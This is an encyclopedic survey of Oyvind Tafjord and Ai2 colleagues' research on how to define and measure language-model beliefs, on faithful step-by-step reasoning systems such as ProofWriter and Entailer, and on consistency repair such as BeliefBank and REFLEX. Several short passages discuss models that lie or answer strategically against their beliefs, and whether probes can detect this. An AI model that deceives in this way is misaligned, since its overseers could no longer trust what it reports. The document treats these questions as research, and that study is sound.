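# Oyvind Tafjord's research on language model beliefs and faithful reasoning

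## The program and its definition of belief

Oyvind Tafjord is an AI researcher who spent much of the 2010s and early 2020s at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory in Seattle. Between 2020 and 2023, Tafjord, Peter Clark and a small group of co-authors built question-answering systems that state, in English, the beliefs behind an answer. Users could then check whether those beliefs were consistent and follow the steps from them to the answer. The work relies on a simple definition of belief, under which a language model believes a statement if it answers "yes" when asked whether it is true.

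### People and papers

Tafjord earned a doctorate in theoretical physics from Princeton in 1999 and was chief architect of Wolfram|Alpha, a question-answering engine, according to an old AI2 staff page, *Oyvind Tafjord*. At Ai2, Tafjord joined Aristo, a team working on systems that reason about science. An undated seminar notice from the Santa Fe Institute lists Clark, Tafjord's most frequent co-author, as senior director and interim chief executive of Ai2. Bhavana Dalvi Mishra, also at Ai2, worked on the reasoning systems, and Nora Kassner, who was at both Ai2 and LMU Munich in 2021, led two papers on consistency.

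The bibliography dblp's *Oyvind Tafjord* gives the sequence. Author order suggests that Tafjord led ProofWriter, Macaw and Entailer.

- RuleTaker (2020): Clark, Tafjord and Richardson trained a model to draw conclusions from small sets of rules written in English.
- ProofWriter (2020): Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark had a model write out implications and proofs.
- EntailmentBank (2021): Dalvi Mishra and colleagues collected trees of reasoning steps that lead from known facts to an answer.
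- Macaw (2021): Tafjord and Clark released a general question-answering model.
- BeliefBank (2021): Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2021), in *BeliefBank*, gave such a model a lasting memory of its own answers.
- TeachMe (2022): Dalvi Mishra, Tafjord and Clark let users correct a system's mistaken beliefs.
- Entailer (2022): Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark (2022), in *Entailer*, derived answers from statements that the model itself accepts.
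- REFLEX (2023): Kassner and colleagues combined chains of reasoning with the repair of contradictions, as the abstract in the ACL Anthology's *Oyvind Tafjord* explains.
- BaRDa (2023): Clark, Dalvi Mishra and Tafjord built a dataset that separates factual accuracy from reasoning ability.

Tafjord then worked on OLMo, a language model that Ai2 released with its training data and code, and on OLMES, a standard for evaluating models. By June 2025 Tafjord was at Google DeepMind. ML Anthology's *Tafjord, Oyvind* lists two papers at the 2026 ICLR conference, one on teaching models new words and one on how models reason about other people's minds. The positions on belief come from joint papers and are not a personal statement by Tafjord about AI or its risks.

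### The models and the basic terms

A pretrained language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict missing or upcoming words. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as questions paired with answers. T5 is a family of pretrained models from Google that handle every task by turning one text into another, and Macaw is T5 fine-tuned on about 400,000 question-answer pairs. In BeliefBank, Kassner and colleagues left Macaw unchanged. They asked it questions, restricted its answers to "yes" or "no", and recorded each answer with the model's confidence.

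Entailer uses a version of T5 with 11 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). Tafjord and colleagues trained it to propose premises for a statement, score whether a statement is true, and score whether a step from premises to a conclusion is valid. The two kinds of scoring make self-querying possible, which means asking a model in a separate question whether it accepts something it has generated. For example, to support the claim that a paperclip is made of metal, the model proposes that a paperclip is made of steel and that steel is a metal. When queried separately, it gives the first premise a score of 0.995 and the step as a whole 0.998. Any score above 0.5 counts as acceptance.

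The paperclip step is an entailment, meaning that a reasonable person would draw the conclusion if the premises were true. This standard is looser than logical deduction, and Tafjord and colleagues warn that their "proofs" lack the guarantees of formal ones. An entailment can also hold when a premise is false. In one of its early failures, Entailer argued that a rabbit has six legs because a rabbit is an animal and animals have six legs. The conclusion follows from the premises, but the second premise is false. This is why the system has to check the premises and the inference separately before using them in an answer.

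### A "yes" as a belief

The Entailer paper defines a model as believing a statement if it answers "yes" when asked whether the statement is true. The paper calls this a simple operational definition and adds that others would also work. The definition comes from a familiar idea in philosophy, that an agent believes a statement if it acts as though the statement were true. A question-answering system can do little except answer, so its answers have to count as its actions.

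BeliefBank stores each belief as a sentence, a label of true or false, and a weight between 0 and 1. The entry ("a poodle is a dog", T, 0.9) records a fairly strong belief that poodles are dogs. The label F means that the system believes the sentence's negation. This assumes that a model which answers "no" to a sentence would answer "yes" to its negation, which models do not reliably do.

Tafjord and colleagues prefer "belief" to "knowledge" because a model's opinions may be wrong, as Macaw's often were. On BeliefBank's test questions about animals and plants, the unaided model accepted about 98% of the true statements, but only about 54% of the statements it accepted were true. For instance, it agreed that a poodle is a bathroom. Under the working definition, the model believes this. Many readers will feel that it merely said "yes" to an odd question without believing the answer, but the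 definition doesn't distinguish between the two.

Both papers also describe a richer standard of belief. Kassner and colleagues write that we expect a system that believes eagles are birds to give the same answer when the question is rephrased, and to answer correctly about implications, such as whether eagles lay eggs. They add that the expectation about implications depends on what else the system knows and how well it can reason.

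A real transcript in the BeliefBank paper shows how far apart the two standards are. A model answered "yes" when asked whether oxygen is colorless, but "blue" when asked what color oxygen is. It also named oxygen as the gas that plants produce, then said that the gas plants produce is green. The working definition applies directly only to the yes/no question, and by that answer the model believes that oxygen is colorless. If we suppose that the model would also assent to its other answers rephrased as statements, the definition allows it to believe at the same time that oxygen is blue and that the gas from plants is green.

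By the richer standard, the model has no settled belief about the color of oxygen. It answered "colorless" and "blue" to nearly the same question. Liquid oxygen is pale blue, so the model may have drawn on text about the liquid, but its answer would still have depended on the wording. "Green" conflicts with what the model's other answers imply, and not knowing which gas was meant can't explain the error, because the model had just identified it.

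The group's thin definition of belief allows a system to hold inconsistent beliefs, so researchers can measure their consistency and improve it. The richer standard would rule this out, because a system would have to be consistent before it counted as believing anything. The thin definition therefore seems sensible, provided nobody takes a single "yes" as evidence of belief in the richer sense.

### What a "yes" can hide

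Some of the trouble with asking is technical. A model may agree by saying "yeah" or "indeed", or may decline to answer, so the probability of the word "yes" understates its agreement. Hofweber, Hase and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, propose a correction. Take the total probability of all the ways of assenting to a statement p, written as(p), and of all the ways of dissenting, ds(p). The model's credence, or strength of belief, is then

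cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p)).

If a model assigns a probability of 0.3 to assent, 0.1 to dissent and the rest to evasions, its credence is 0.75. Counting only "yes" and "no" approximates this, and is close to what BeliefBank had done with Macaw three years earlier. The formula accounts for synonyms in the reply but not for the wording of the question, so one also has to ask the question in several ways and check whether the answer stays the same.

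A deeper worry is that the model may have learned what to say without the reply reflecting anything it represents as true. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, argue that a model asked about its beliefs only has to produce a reply that accords with its training, and probably does not introspect and report a stored judgment. Everything in the prompt can affect that reply, so no wording of the question avoids the problem. In *Peter Hase on LLM Beliefs and Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, an interview with Filan, Hase, a co-author of the credence proposal, suggested that inconsistent answers may come from a model imitating different kinds of people as the wording changes. Filan raised the possibility that a model could believe one thing and say another for strategic reasons.

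Hase replies by openly stating the assumptions that the model understands the question, is trying to be honest and is cooperating. Hofweber and colleagues accordingly say that they measure "revealed belief", and that the method fails for a model that has learned to lie. Assuming cooperation carries little risk for Macaw, since its training gave it no evident reason to mislead anyone. The assumption is much riskier for models that pursue goals over long tasks.

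### Reading beliefs from the inside

The rival method examines the network's internal activity instead of its answer. As a model processes a sentence, each layer represents the words as lists of numbers. A probe is a small separate classifier that uses those numbers to estimate whether the model represents the sentence as true. If the probe worked, it could detect when a model's output contradicts its beliefs.

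Levinstein and Herrmann tested two kinds of probe on LLaMA 30b, a model from Meta. The first, developed by Azaria and Mitchell, learns from sentences that people have labeled true or false. The versions that Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt were right 81 to 83% of the time on scientific facts from a dataset held out of training. They then negated sentences, so that "The earth orbits the sun" became "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", and accuracy fell to between 37 and 41%, below chance. Even after they added the original facts and a set of negated statements about companies to the training data, accuracy on the negated facts reached only 53 to 60%.

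The second kind of probe, Contrast-Consistent Search, comes from Burns and colleagues and needs no labels. It takes a sentence and its negation and looks for a pattern in the model's internal activity that gives one a high probability and the other a low one, with the two adding up to 1. The method relies on truth fitting this pattern, but the presence of the word "not" fits it too, and the rebuilt probes mostly detected that. In the last layer, they gave sentences without a negation an average probability of 0.968 and negated sentences 0.035, whether or not the sentences were true. Their accuracy was between 50 and 57%.

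Levinstein and Herrmann concede that better training data might fix these particular failures, but their conceptual objection is harder to answer. People can label only sentences whose truth they already know, and nearly all the true ones are also commonly believed or easy to check. A probe trained on those labels may therefore learn "true and commonly believed" or "true and easy to check" instead of "true". Replacing the labels with a requirement that probabilities be coherent does not solve this, because the probability that a sentence is true and commonly believed and the probability that it is not both add up to 1 as well.

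Levinstein and Herrmann tested LLaMA but not the T5 family, which has a different architecture, and this limits how far their results apply to the Ai2 work. Burns and colleagues had their best result, 84.8%, on UnifiedQA, a T5-based question-answering model that Tafjord helped to build. Levinstein and Herrmann also suggest further approaches, such as prompting the model to think hard about a sentence before the probe reads it, or using sentences about draws from an urn, where the right probability is known exactly.

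Their paper borrows a further requirement from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding: an internal pattern represents something only if the system uses it. Asking the model has an advantage here that critics of the method tend to overlook. Entailer discards premises that the model does not accept, so the "yes" scores determine which reasons the system may give. At least the system as a whole therefore uses the scores, though whether the network inside it represents anything as true remains open.

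Tafjord's work at Google DeepMind returned to asking models questions, with an external check on their answers. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, taught a small model, Gemma-3-4B-IT, invented words for seven kinds of answer, such as short, flattering or wrong ones, while keeping the rest of the network fixed. They asked the model what each word meant, then replaced the word in the prompt with the model's description. On average, the invented words moved the model's behavior 92% of the way to the target, and the descriptions moved it 83%. The result is evidence that a model's descriptions of its own behavior can be informative, though the experiment did not measure belief.

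They don't always make sense to people, though. The model offered "lack" as a synonym for a word that produced one-sentence answers, and asking for "a lack answer" cut its replies from about 43 sentences to 16. The model's description of another word, which made it overuse "like", achieved only 32% of that word's effect.

In the position paper *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025), Kim, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues accept that conversation may be the wrong tool for a model that deceives, and that inspecting its internals may then be better for high-stakes uses. They also suggest combining the two methods by questioning the model while altering its internal activity and checking whether its explanations still fit.

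### Whether models ought to be coherent

Hofweber and colleagues argue that whether it is wrong for a model's beliefs to conflict depends on how the model was trained. In their account, belief differs from other mental states because its standard of correctness is truth. Someone who falsely believes they are a head chef has made a mistake, but someone who only imagines being one has not. The internal states of a purely pretrained model serve to predict text, so a false picture of the world would still be correct by that standard if it predicted the text well. On this view, such a model has no beliefs, and since its training text contradicts itself, nothing requires it to be consistent.

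Fine-tuning for truthfulness changes this, because it selects internal states partly for producing true statements. Hofweber and colleagues conclude that these states can be beliefs and that the norms of coherence then apply. For degrees of belief, they use an argument from the philosopher James Joyce. If a model has credence 0.6 in both a statement and its negation, the squared distances of those credences from the truth (1 for true, 0 for false) add up to 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52, whichever statement is true. Credences of 0.5 in each would total 0.50 in either case, which is closer to the truth. Anything that aims at truth therefore has a reason to make its credences obey the laws of probability.

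Levinstein and Herrmann are more open to the possibility that pretrained models have beliefs. They point out that an investor who cares only about profit still needs beliefs about companies, and that a system that only predicts words may likewise do better by keeping track of what is true. Hofweber and colleagues accept that tracking truth may improve prediction, but deny that this is enough for a model to have beliefs. The two groups disagree about what a belief is, and experiments on language models will not settle that question.

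The Ai2 systems do fairly well on either view. Entailer's training included 7,013 statements that crowdworkers had marked true or false, so it was trained partly for truth, or at least for what those workers took to be true. Its inconsistencies are harder to interpret, because a model that contradicts itself may be failing as a believer or may have accurately learned contradictory training text. Hofweber and colleagues propose to separate the two by pretraining models on text whose consistency they control. In their early results, the models' probabilities tracked how incoherent the text was.

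## Faithful reasoning: deriving an answer from steps the model accepts

The beliefs a model states about a question may not explain its answer, because the model may have reached the answer another way. Tafjord and co-authors therefore built systems that derive the answer from stated steps. They call this reasoning "faithful", a word researchers use in several ways.

### What "faithful" can mean

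Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish a plausible explanation, which convinces people, from a faithful one, which accurately reflects how the model reached its output. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction about whether a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. If the explanation is convincing but unfaithful, the judge may act on reasons that played no part in the prediction.

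Step-by-step reasoning can be called "faithful" because the conclusion follows from the steps, because the system used the steps to choose its answer, or because the steps describe the computation inside the network. For example, a system might say that a paperclip is made of metal because it is made of steel and steel is a metal. That argument is valid, but the system could have chosen "metal" first and written the argument afterwards. Even if it did use the premises, the steps may not match its internal computation.

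A small experiment in *Deductive Logic in Language Models* (2025) shows how much the steps a model writes can differ from its computation. A six-layer transformer (the type of network behind current language models) learned to write out the path from the root of a tree to a given leaf. Internally, it searched backward from the leaf and had to find the whole path before writing the first point. It wrote the correct path, but in the opposite order to its search.

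The Ai2 systems aim for valid steps, and their design guarantees that they use those steps to choose an answer. The steps aren't meant to describe the network's internals. In *Language Models with Rationality*, Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2023) call their explanations faithful to the overall system, meaning the language model plus the program around it, and make no claim about how the model reasons internally.

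This guarantee is limited, but anyone can confirm it by reading the algorithm. When a single model writes both the explanation and the answer, researchers have to test for faithfulness indirectly. *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023) argues that the existing tests only check whether a model's outputs agree with one another. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), validating such tests is still an open problem.

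### RuleTaker: answers without proofs

The group's first system in this line of work gave answers without reasons. In *Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language*, Clark, Tafjord and Richardson (2020) trained a transformer called RoBERTa to label statements true or false, given small sets of facts and rules in English. One set includes "Bob is big", "Big people are rough" and "All rough people are green". Concluding that Bob is green takes two rules in a row, so the question has depth 2. Because the facts and rules change from question to question, the model cannot rely on general knowledge.

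After training on questions up to depth 3, the RuleTaker model answered 97.6% of depth-5 questions correctly. Clark and colleagues left open whether the model was "reasoning", and even what that would mean for a neural network. One of their checks gives grounds for doubt. When they deleted a sentence needed to prove a true statement, the answer should always have changed to false, but it changed only 81% of the time.

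Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, found a larger failure in BERT, a similar model. They first constructed parameters that let BERT solve simple logic puzzles of this kind perfectly, which showed that it could do so in principle. They then trained it on puzzles from one random generator and tested it on puzzles from another. At depth 6, accuracy was 95.5% on puzzles from the training generator and 57.3% on puzzles from the other, although the rules of logic were the same.

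BERT had learned statistical cues. For example, a given statement is more likely to be provable in a puzzle with more rules, so the number of rules alone helps predict the answer. High accuracy on such puzzles is therefore weak evidence that a model derived its answers from the rules.

### ProofWriter: one inference at a time

In *ProofWriter*, Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark (2020) trained T5 to produce proofs as well as answers, and compared two methods. The all-at-once version writes the answer and then a complete proof. The iterative version is given the facts and rules without the question, and writes one new conclusion that follows from a single rule. A simple program adds this conclusion to the text and runs the model again, repeating until the model produces no new conclusions. The program then looks for the statement in question among the conclusions.

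In the iterative version, the model only has to make one inference at a time, however long the proof. Suppose the facts include that Charlie is blue and big. The model uses a rule that blue people are kind to conclude that Charlie is kind. It adds this to the facts, then uses a rule that kind people are young to conclude that Charlie is young. Finally, it uses a rule that big, young people are quiet to conclude that Charlie is quiet.

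The benefit appears when proofs are longer than those in the training data. Both versions below were trained on questions up to depth 3 and scored on questions at depth 5. Statements the system cannot prove count as false in the closed-world data, while in the open-world data they count as unknown unless the system can disprove them.

| Version and data | Correct answers | Correct proofs |
|---|---:|---:|
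| All at once, closed-world | 72.9% | 27.4% |
| Iterative, closed-world | 98.9% | 87.8% |
| All at once, open-world | 93.7% | 35.1% |
| Iterative, open-world | 98.8% | 86.4% |

The all-at-once version wrote slightly better proofs on shallow closed-world questions, so the iterative method's advantage is in generalizing beyond its training. The open-world results also show why a correct answer is weak evidence of a correct proof. The all-at-once model gave the right answer with a wrong proof on at least 58.6% of the depth-5 questions. It wrote the answer before the proof, so the proof could not have influenced the answer.

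Tafjord and colleagues tried to fix this by asking the model about each step of a finished proof separately. The check worked well at familiar depths, but at depth 5 only 13.8% of the closed-world proofs were both correct and verifiable. The iterative version doesn't need this check because its proofs consist of inferences the model has already made.

Researchers still use the RuleTaker and ProofWriter puzzles as tests, as in *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit* (2026). Much larger models also have trouble with depth, though it starts at deeper problems. On the true-or-false questions in *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (2026), GPT-5.5 stayed highly accurate up to depth 16, while the accuracy of most of the other models fell sharply after depth 10.

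### Does it matter when the proof is assembled?

Creswell and Shanahan (2022), in *Faithful Reasoning Using Large Language Models*, object that ProofWriter has to construct its reasoning trace "post-hoc", after generating the conclusions. The program does assemble the proof afterward, by selecting the steps that led to the statement in question. But the model made those inferences before the program had an answer, and the program answers "true" only if they reached the statement, so assembling the proof afterward doesn't make it a rationalization. Creswell and Shanahan also credit ProofWriter with valid reasoning in their comparison of systems.

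Their objection applies more strongly to a model that writes a proof and an answer in one pass, even if the proof comes first. They trained a model to do this on ProofWriter's puzzles and then removed all the facts, leaving only the rules. No valid proof was possible, yet accuracy fell by only about 4 points, to 61.2%. The model evidently got most of its answers without using a proof.

Creswell and Shanahan's own system makes such shortcuts harder. One model selects statements from the context, and another draws a conclusion from them without access to the question. For these puzzles, the model that gives the final answer receives only that conclusion and the question. When Creswell and Shanahan removed the facts, the system's accuracy fell by about 49 points, mainly because it correctly reported that it could not answer. Like iterative ProofWriter, the system controls what information each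 part receives, which is a more reliable way to make a system use its reasoning than training it to write good explanations.

Iterative ProofWriter proves everything it can before using the question, which is wasteful, and someone has to supply all the facts. Entailer addresses both problems by starting from a possible answer and drawing the facts from the model's own beliefs.

### EntailmentBank: examples of everyday inference

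To learn this, Entailer needed examples of inferences in ordinary language. *Explaining Answers with Entailment Trees* (Dalvi, Jansen and colleagues, 2021) provided them in EntailmentBank, a dataset of reasoning trees for the correct answers to 1,840 grade-school science questions. The trees contain 5,881 steps in total. Three student annotators wrote the trees from a collection of science facts, adding any that were missing, and a second annotator reviewed each step. The work took about 600 paid hours.

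A typical step combines two facts, that reflective objects reflect light and that a mirror is a reflective object, to conclude that a mirror reflects light. Annotators aimed to include everything a young child would need to know. They judged each step by the everyday standard of entailment rather than the formal logic behind ProofWriter's puzzles.

EntailmentBank contains only good inferences, so a model trained on it alone would not learn to recognize bad ones. Tafjord and colleagues used an early version of Entailer to generate arguments for wrong answers, and crowdworkers judged the premises and the inferences separately. Their judgments added 3,391 labeled inferences and the labeled premises to the training data.

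### How Entailer finds an answer

Entailer works by backward chaining, which means starting from a candidate answer and looking for premises that would support it. In its most accurate setup, it answers a multiple-choice question as follows:

1. A separate model turns each option into a statement, such as "A suit of armor conducts electricity".
2. Entailer generates six sets of premises that might support the statement.
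3. By self-querying, it scores the truth of each premise and the validity of each inference, and discards any set with a score below 0.5.
4. It multiplies the scores within each remaining set and keeps the set with the highest product.
5. It then tries to prove each premise in the same way, generating one set of premises each time, down to a maximum depth of three.
6. After doing this for every option, it chooses the one with the highest-scoring proof.

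For a statement H with premises p₁ to pₙ, the score in step 4 is

proof score(H) = s(p₁) × s(p₂) × … × s(pₙ) × e,

where e is the score of the inference from the premises to H. Each s(p) starts as the premise's direct score, which is how strongly the model accepts the premise when asked about it alone. If Entailer finds a proof of the premise that scores higher, the proof score replaces the direct score.

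The suit of armor example comes from the Entailer paper, but the numbers here are invented. Suppose the model gives the statement that a suit of armor conducts electricity a direct score of only 0.60. It then generates two premises, that a suit of armor is made of metal (0.98) and that metals conduct electricity (0.97), and scores the inference 0.95. The proof score is 0.98 × 0.97 × 0.95, or about 0.90, which is higher than the direct score because the premises and the inference all score highly.

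Entailer next looks for support for the premises. Suppose it proposes that a suit of armor is made of steel (0.96) and that steel is a metal (0.99), with an inference score of 0.98. The product is about 0.93, lower than the premise's existing score of 0.98, so Entailer discards the new step. Because every added step multiplies the score by a number no greater than 1, a proof grows only where the model is more confident in the supporting statements and the inference than in the statement they support. Proofs end at statements that the model strongly accepts, whether or not they are true.

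Entailer makes one exception to keeping the higher score: it always ranks answer options by their proof scores, even when an option's direct score is higher. Even if the model is nearly certain that Jupiter is the largest planet in the solar system, that option still needs a proof of at least one step. This rule guarantees that the system chose its answer by the stated reasoning.

Tafjord and colleagues also tried choosing the answer with the highest score of either kind, direct or proof, but this loses the guarantee that the proof shown is what decided the answer. Suppose option A has a direct score of 0.97 and a proof score of 0.80, while option B scores 0.55 and 0.90. The combined system picks A because of its direct score, although B has the better proof. The chosen answer lacked the best proof on 16.8% of the questions in one test set and 14.2% in the other, and combining the scores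 did not significantly improve accuracy.

### Accuracy, cost and human judgments

The two test sets, neither of which Entailer had trained on, were OBQA, which covers elementary science, and QuaRTz, which covers relationships such as how a sunscreen's strength affects the protection it gives. Entailer answered 75.2% of OBQA questions and 75.4% of QuaRTz questions correctly when it chose by proof. When the same model scored the options directly, it got 75.2% and 74.1%. Requiring a proof therefore didn't lower accuracy or significantly improve it.

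Answering a four-option question took about 360 seconds on one GPU with proofs up to three steps deep, and about 80 seconds with one-step proofs. The deeper proofs did not significantly improve accuracy, so their main benefit was a fuller explanation.

Tafjord and colleagues asked six annotators from their institute to compare 100 pairs, each with one proof from Entailer and one explanation from Macaw. The annotators did not know that the explanations came from different systems. They judged that the conclusion clearly followed from the premises in over 70% of Entailer's proofs, compared with 34% of Macaw's explanations. They preferred Entailer's version 57% of the time and Macaw's 23%.

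For example, to explain why plants need light for glucose, Macaw twice repeated that a plant requires sunlight for photosynthesis, while Entailer gave the missing link, that photosynthesis produces glucose. The study covered only one-step proofs of correct answers, so it did not measure how well people can spot a bad argument for a wrong answer. Macaw was also trained differently from Entailer, so the comparison cannot show how much self-querying helped.

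Tafjord and colleagues examined the 51 OBQA questions that Entailer answered correctly when asked directly but incorrectly when it used proofs. False beliefs caused 33% of these errors and flawed questions 20%. The other 47% were reasoning errors, such as arguing that cooking food requires a fire because cooking requires heat and fire can provide heat. Overall accuracy on OBQA was the same for both methods, so proofs must have corrected about as many wrong answers as they introduced.

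Near-tautologies, in which a premise almost repeats the conclusion, were the largest group of reasoning errors, at 20% of the total. When a premise only rewords the answer, its score is close to the answer's direct score, so the system is in effect guessing directly. This is a weakness in the guarantee, because the system still chose the answer by its proof but the proof explains very little.

### Who decides whether a step is valid?

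Entailer checks an inference by asking the same model another question, so a step can pass because the model wrongly accepts it. The training data was also noisy, because people disagree about which everyday inferences are valid. In *Enhancing Systematic Decompositional Natural Language Inference Using Informal Logic*, Weir, Sanders and colleagues (2024), including Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark, found that annotators had agreed on only 70% of their judgments about Entailer's inferences.

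Weir and colleagues replaced the single yes-or-no judgment with ratings from 1 to 5. Annotators rated whether each premise was relevant, redundant and, for science questions, true, and then whether the premises together were sufficient. In one argument, the premises were that the Grand Canyon's landscape has become wider and that erosion can change a landscape, and the conclusion was that erosion made the canyon wide. It scored only 2 for sufficiency because the premises don't establish that erosion caused the widening. Raw agreement rose to 79% under this scheme, though the annotators were four of the paper's authors and had developed the detailed instructions together.

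Under the stricter standard, Entailer scored only 48 out of 100 when judging inferences on science questions. The measure penalizes accepting bad steps more than rejecting good ones. GPT-4 scored 59 with the new instructions, and a much smaller model trained on GPT-4's judgments scored 66.

Weir and colleagues then built TreeWise, a successor that searches for proofs in a similar way but bases them on documents instead of the model's own beliefs. Its accuracy on EntailmentBank questions rose from 72.8% to 79.2% when it used judges trained on the new standard, and GPT-4 rated its proofs as sounder. Checking inferences better can thus improve answers as well as explanations. Better checking doesn't help when a model accepts contradictory premises, and Tafjord and colleagues acknowledge that Entailer can't handle this.

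## Consistency: finding and repairing contradictions between beliefs

BeliefBank, which the group built a year before Entailer, deals with contradictions by comparing a model's answers with one another and changing those that fit badly with the rest. REFLEX later applied this kind of repair to Entailer's chains of premises, and TeachMe let people correct false beliefs. All three leave the language model itself unchanged.

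### What the consistency score measures

Kassner and colleagues measure consistency with rules such as "if something is a dog, it has a tail". A rule applies when the system believes its condition. If the system believes the condition but not the conclusion, it violates the rule. The score is

consistency = 1 − (rules violated / rules that apply).

If 50 rules apply and the system violates 10 of them, it scores 0.8, or 80%.

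A high score doesn't mean that the beliefs are true. A system that believes a whale is a fish and has gills satisfies the rule that fish have gills. A system can also score well by believing very little, because few rules then apply. For example, in *Logically Consistent Language Models via Neuro-Symbolic Integration*, Calanzone, Teso and Vergari (2025) fine-tuned Macaw on a small set of mostly false statements, and it learned to call almost everything false. Its consistency was 72%, but it scored only 3 out of 100 on F1, an accuracy measure that combines the share of accepted statements that are true with the share of true statements that the system accepts.

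Consistent answers don't prove that a model believes what it says, since a careful liar's answers would also be consistent. A model may also hold a belief and still contradict itself, because a decision maker can truthfully hold beliefs that are not fully coherent, as *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) notes. *Illusions of Confidence?* (2026) reasonably treats consistent answers about a fact and its neighbors as evidence that makes a structured belief more likely but doesn't prove it.

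### BeliefBank: changing the answers that fit worst

BeliefBank stores Macaw's answers and uses a standard solver to reconcile them with a set of rules supplied by people. The solver labels every statement true or false so that the total penalty is as low as possible. Each broken rule adds its weight to the penalty, and each overruled answer adds Macaw's confidence in that answer, scaled by a tuned factor. Minimizing this penalty is a weighted MaxSAT problem.

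In one case from the paper, Macaw believed that a pine is a plant, a tree and a vertebrate. Suppose, using invented weights, that its confidence is 0.9 for "plant" and "tree" and 0.7 for "vertebrate". The rule that nothing is both a plant and a vertebrate has an invented weight of 1.0, and the rule that trees are plants has one of 0.8.

| Repair | Cost |
|---|---:|
| Keep all three beliefs | 1.0 |
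| Drop "vertebrate" | 0.7 |
| Drop "plant" | 0.9 + 0.8 = 1.7 |
| Drop "plant" and "tree" | 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8 |

The solver drops "vertebrate", as the real system did. If the rule against being both a plant and a vertebrate had a weight of only 0.6, keeping all three beliefs would carry the lowest total penalty, and the contradiction would remain.

BeliefBank also gives Macaw some of its stored beliefs as context for new questions. For example, Macaw wrongly said that swallows have gills, but answered correctly when given its earlier answer that swallows are not fish. The system supplies three beliefs at a time. It either picks them at random from those about the same animal or plant, or uses the rules to find the ones that a wrong answer would contradict most strongly.

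The test data covered 85 animals and plants, with 12,525 labeled facts and 2,612 rules. Kassner and colleagues selected the implications by hand from ConceptNet, a database of everyday knowledge. They derived rules about what excludes what from the categories in ConceptNet and WordNet, a dictionary database. The questions arrived in ten batches, and these were the scores after the last one:

| System | F1 | Consistency |
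|---|---:|---:|
| Macaw alone | 69.3 | 72.5% |
| With random beliefs about the same entity as context | 77.8 | 72.3% |
| With the most relevant beliefs as context | 79.5 | 81.0% |
| With the solver | 85.8 | 96.0% |
| With the solver and relevant context | 86.6 | 97.0% |

The gain in F1 is more informative than the solver's high consistency, because the consistency score counts violations of the rules that the solver enforces. The random context also raised F1, by 8.5 points, while consistency stayed the same.

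Both mechanisms can introduce errors. Macaw correctly answered that a rat is not a cat, but the solver reversed this because rats catch mice, have tails and share other features with cats. Each clue was weak, but together they outweighed a strong rule that a rat is not a feline. The clues evidently came from rules that run backward, such as "if something has a tail, it is a dog, or a cat, or another animal with a tail". Kassner and colleagues had added these rules to discourage the solver from removing contradictions by marking everything false. Context can also spread an error. When Macaw was given its earlier wrong answer that a poodle is not a mammal, it changed its answer on whether a poodle is a dog from yes to no.

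### Finding the rules automatically

BeliefBank needs people to supply its rules, which limits it to subjects they have covered. Mitchell, Noh and colleagues (2022) removed this requirement with ConCoRD, described in *Enhancing Self-Consistency and Performance of Pre-Trained Language Models through Natural Language Inference*. ConCoRD finds the links between answers using a separate model trained to judge whether one sentence implies or contradicts another. On BeliefBank's questions, it raised Macaw's F1 from 83.1 to 91.4 and its consistency from 83.5% to 92.0%. Macaw's starting scores differ from those in the BeliefBank paper, so only the gains within each study are informative. Using BeliefBank's own rules instead of the estimated links made the answers more consistent (93.4%) but less accurate (F1 of 86.2).

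In *Maieutic Prompting*, Jung, Welleck and colleagues (2022) tested a method that also generates new statements. It asks GPT-3 to explain why a claim might be true and why it might be false, then repeats this for each explanation. It keeps only branches that end in a statement on which the model is consistent, meaning that it accepts either the statement or its negation but not both. A MaxSAT solver then chooses the answer. Accuracy on Com2Sense, a test of common sense, was 72.5%, compared with 58.1% for ordinary prompting. But the method doesn't check whether GPT-3 accepts the links between statements, so the final argument may include steps that the model would reject.

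### REFLEX: repairing the model's own reasoning

For each answer option, REFLEX uses Entailer's backward chaining and self-querying to build and score chains of premises. These chains form a belief graph, a network of statements joined by rules. REFLEX also adds the negation of each statement, with a penalty if the model accepts both or neither. Another rule requires at least one answer option to be true, and a weaker one discourages accepting more than one. A typical graph has over 350 nodes and 80 constraints, and a MaxSAT solver finds the repair with the lowest total penalty across all the options together.

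One question was about what happens when you heat ice. The model believed that heating ice melts it, that melting leaves a puddle, and that these two statements imply that heating ice leaves a puddle. But it judged the correct option, that heating ice leaves a puddle, to be false. The solver changed this one answer because that resolved the contradiction with the lowest penalty. In other cases, the solver corrects a premise or rejects a bad inference.

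Kassner and colleagues compared REFLEX with Entailer answering directly, without proofs:

| Test set | Consistency, direct | Consistency, REFLEX | Accuracy, direct | Accuracy, REFLEX |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| EntailmentBank | 87.0% | 96.1% | 79.4% | 79.9% |
| OBQA | 88.2% | 95.9% | 74.0% | 75.0% |
| QuaRTz | 85.7% | 96.6% | 80.2% | 80.0% |

Consistency rose by 8 to 11 points, and accuracy hardly changed. Removing the links between statements and their negations lowered consistency the most, from 96.1% to 90.4% on EntailmentBank's development questions. Removing the inference rules lowered it to 93.8%, and removing the rules about answer options lowered it to 95.8%.

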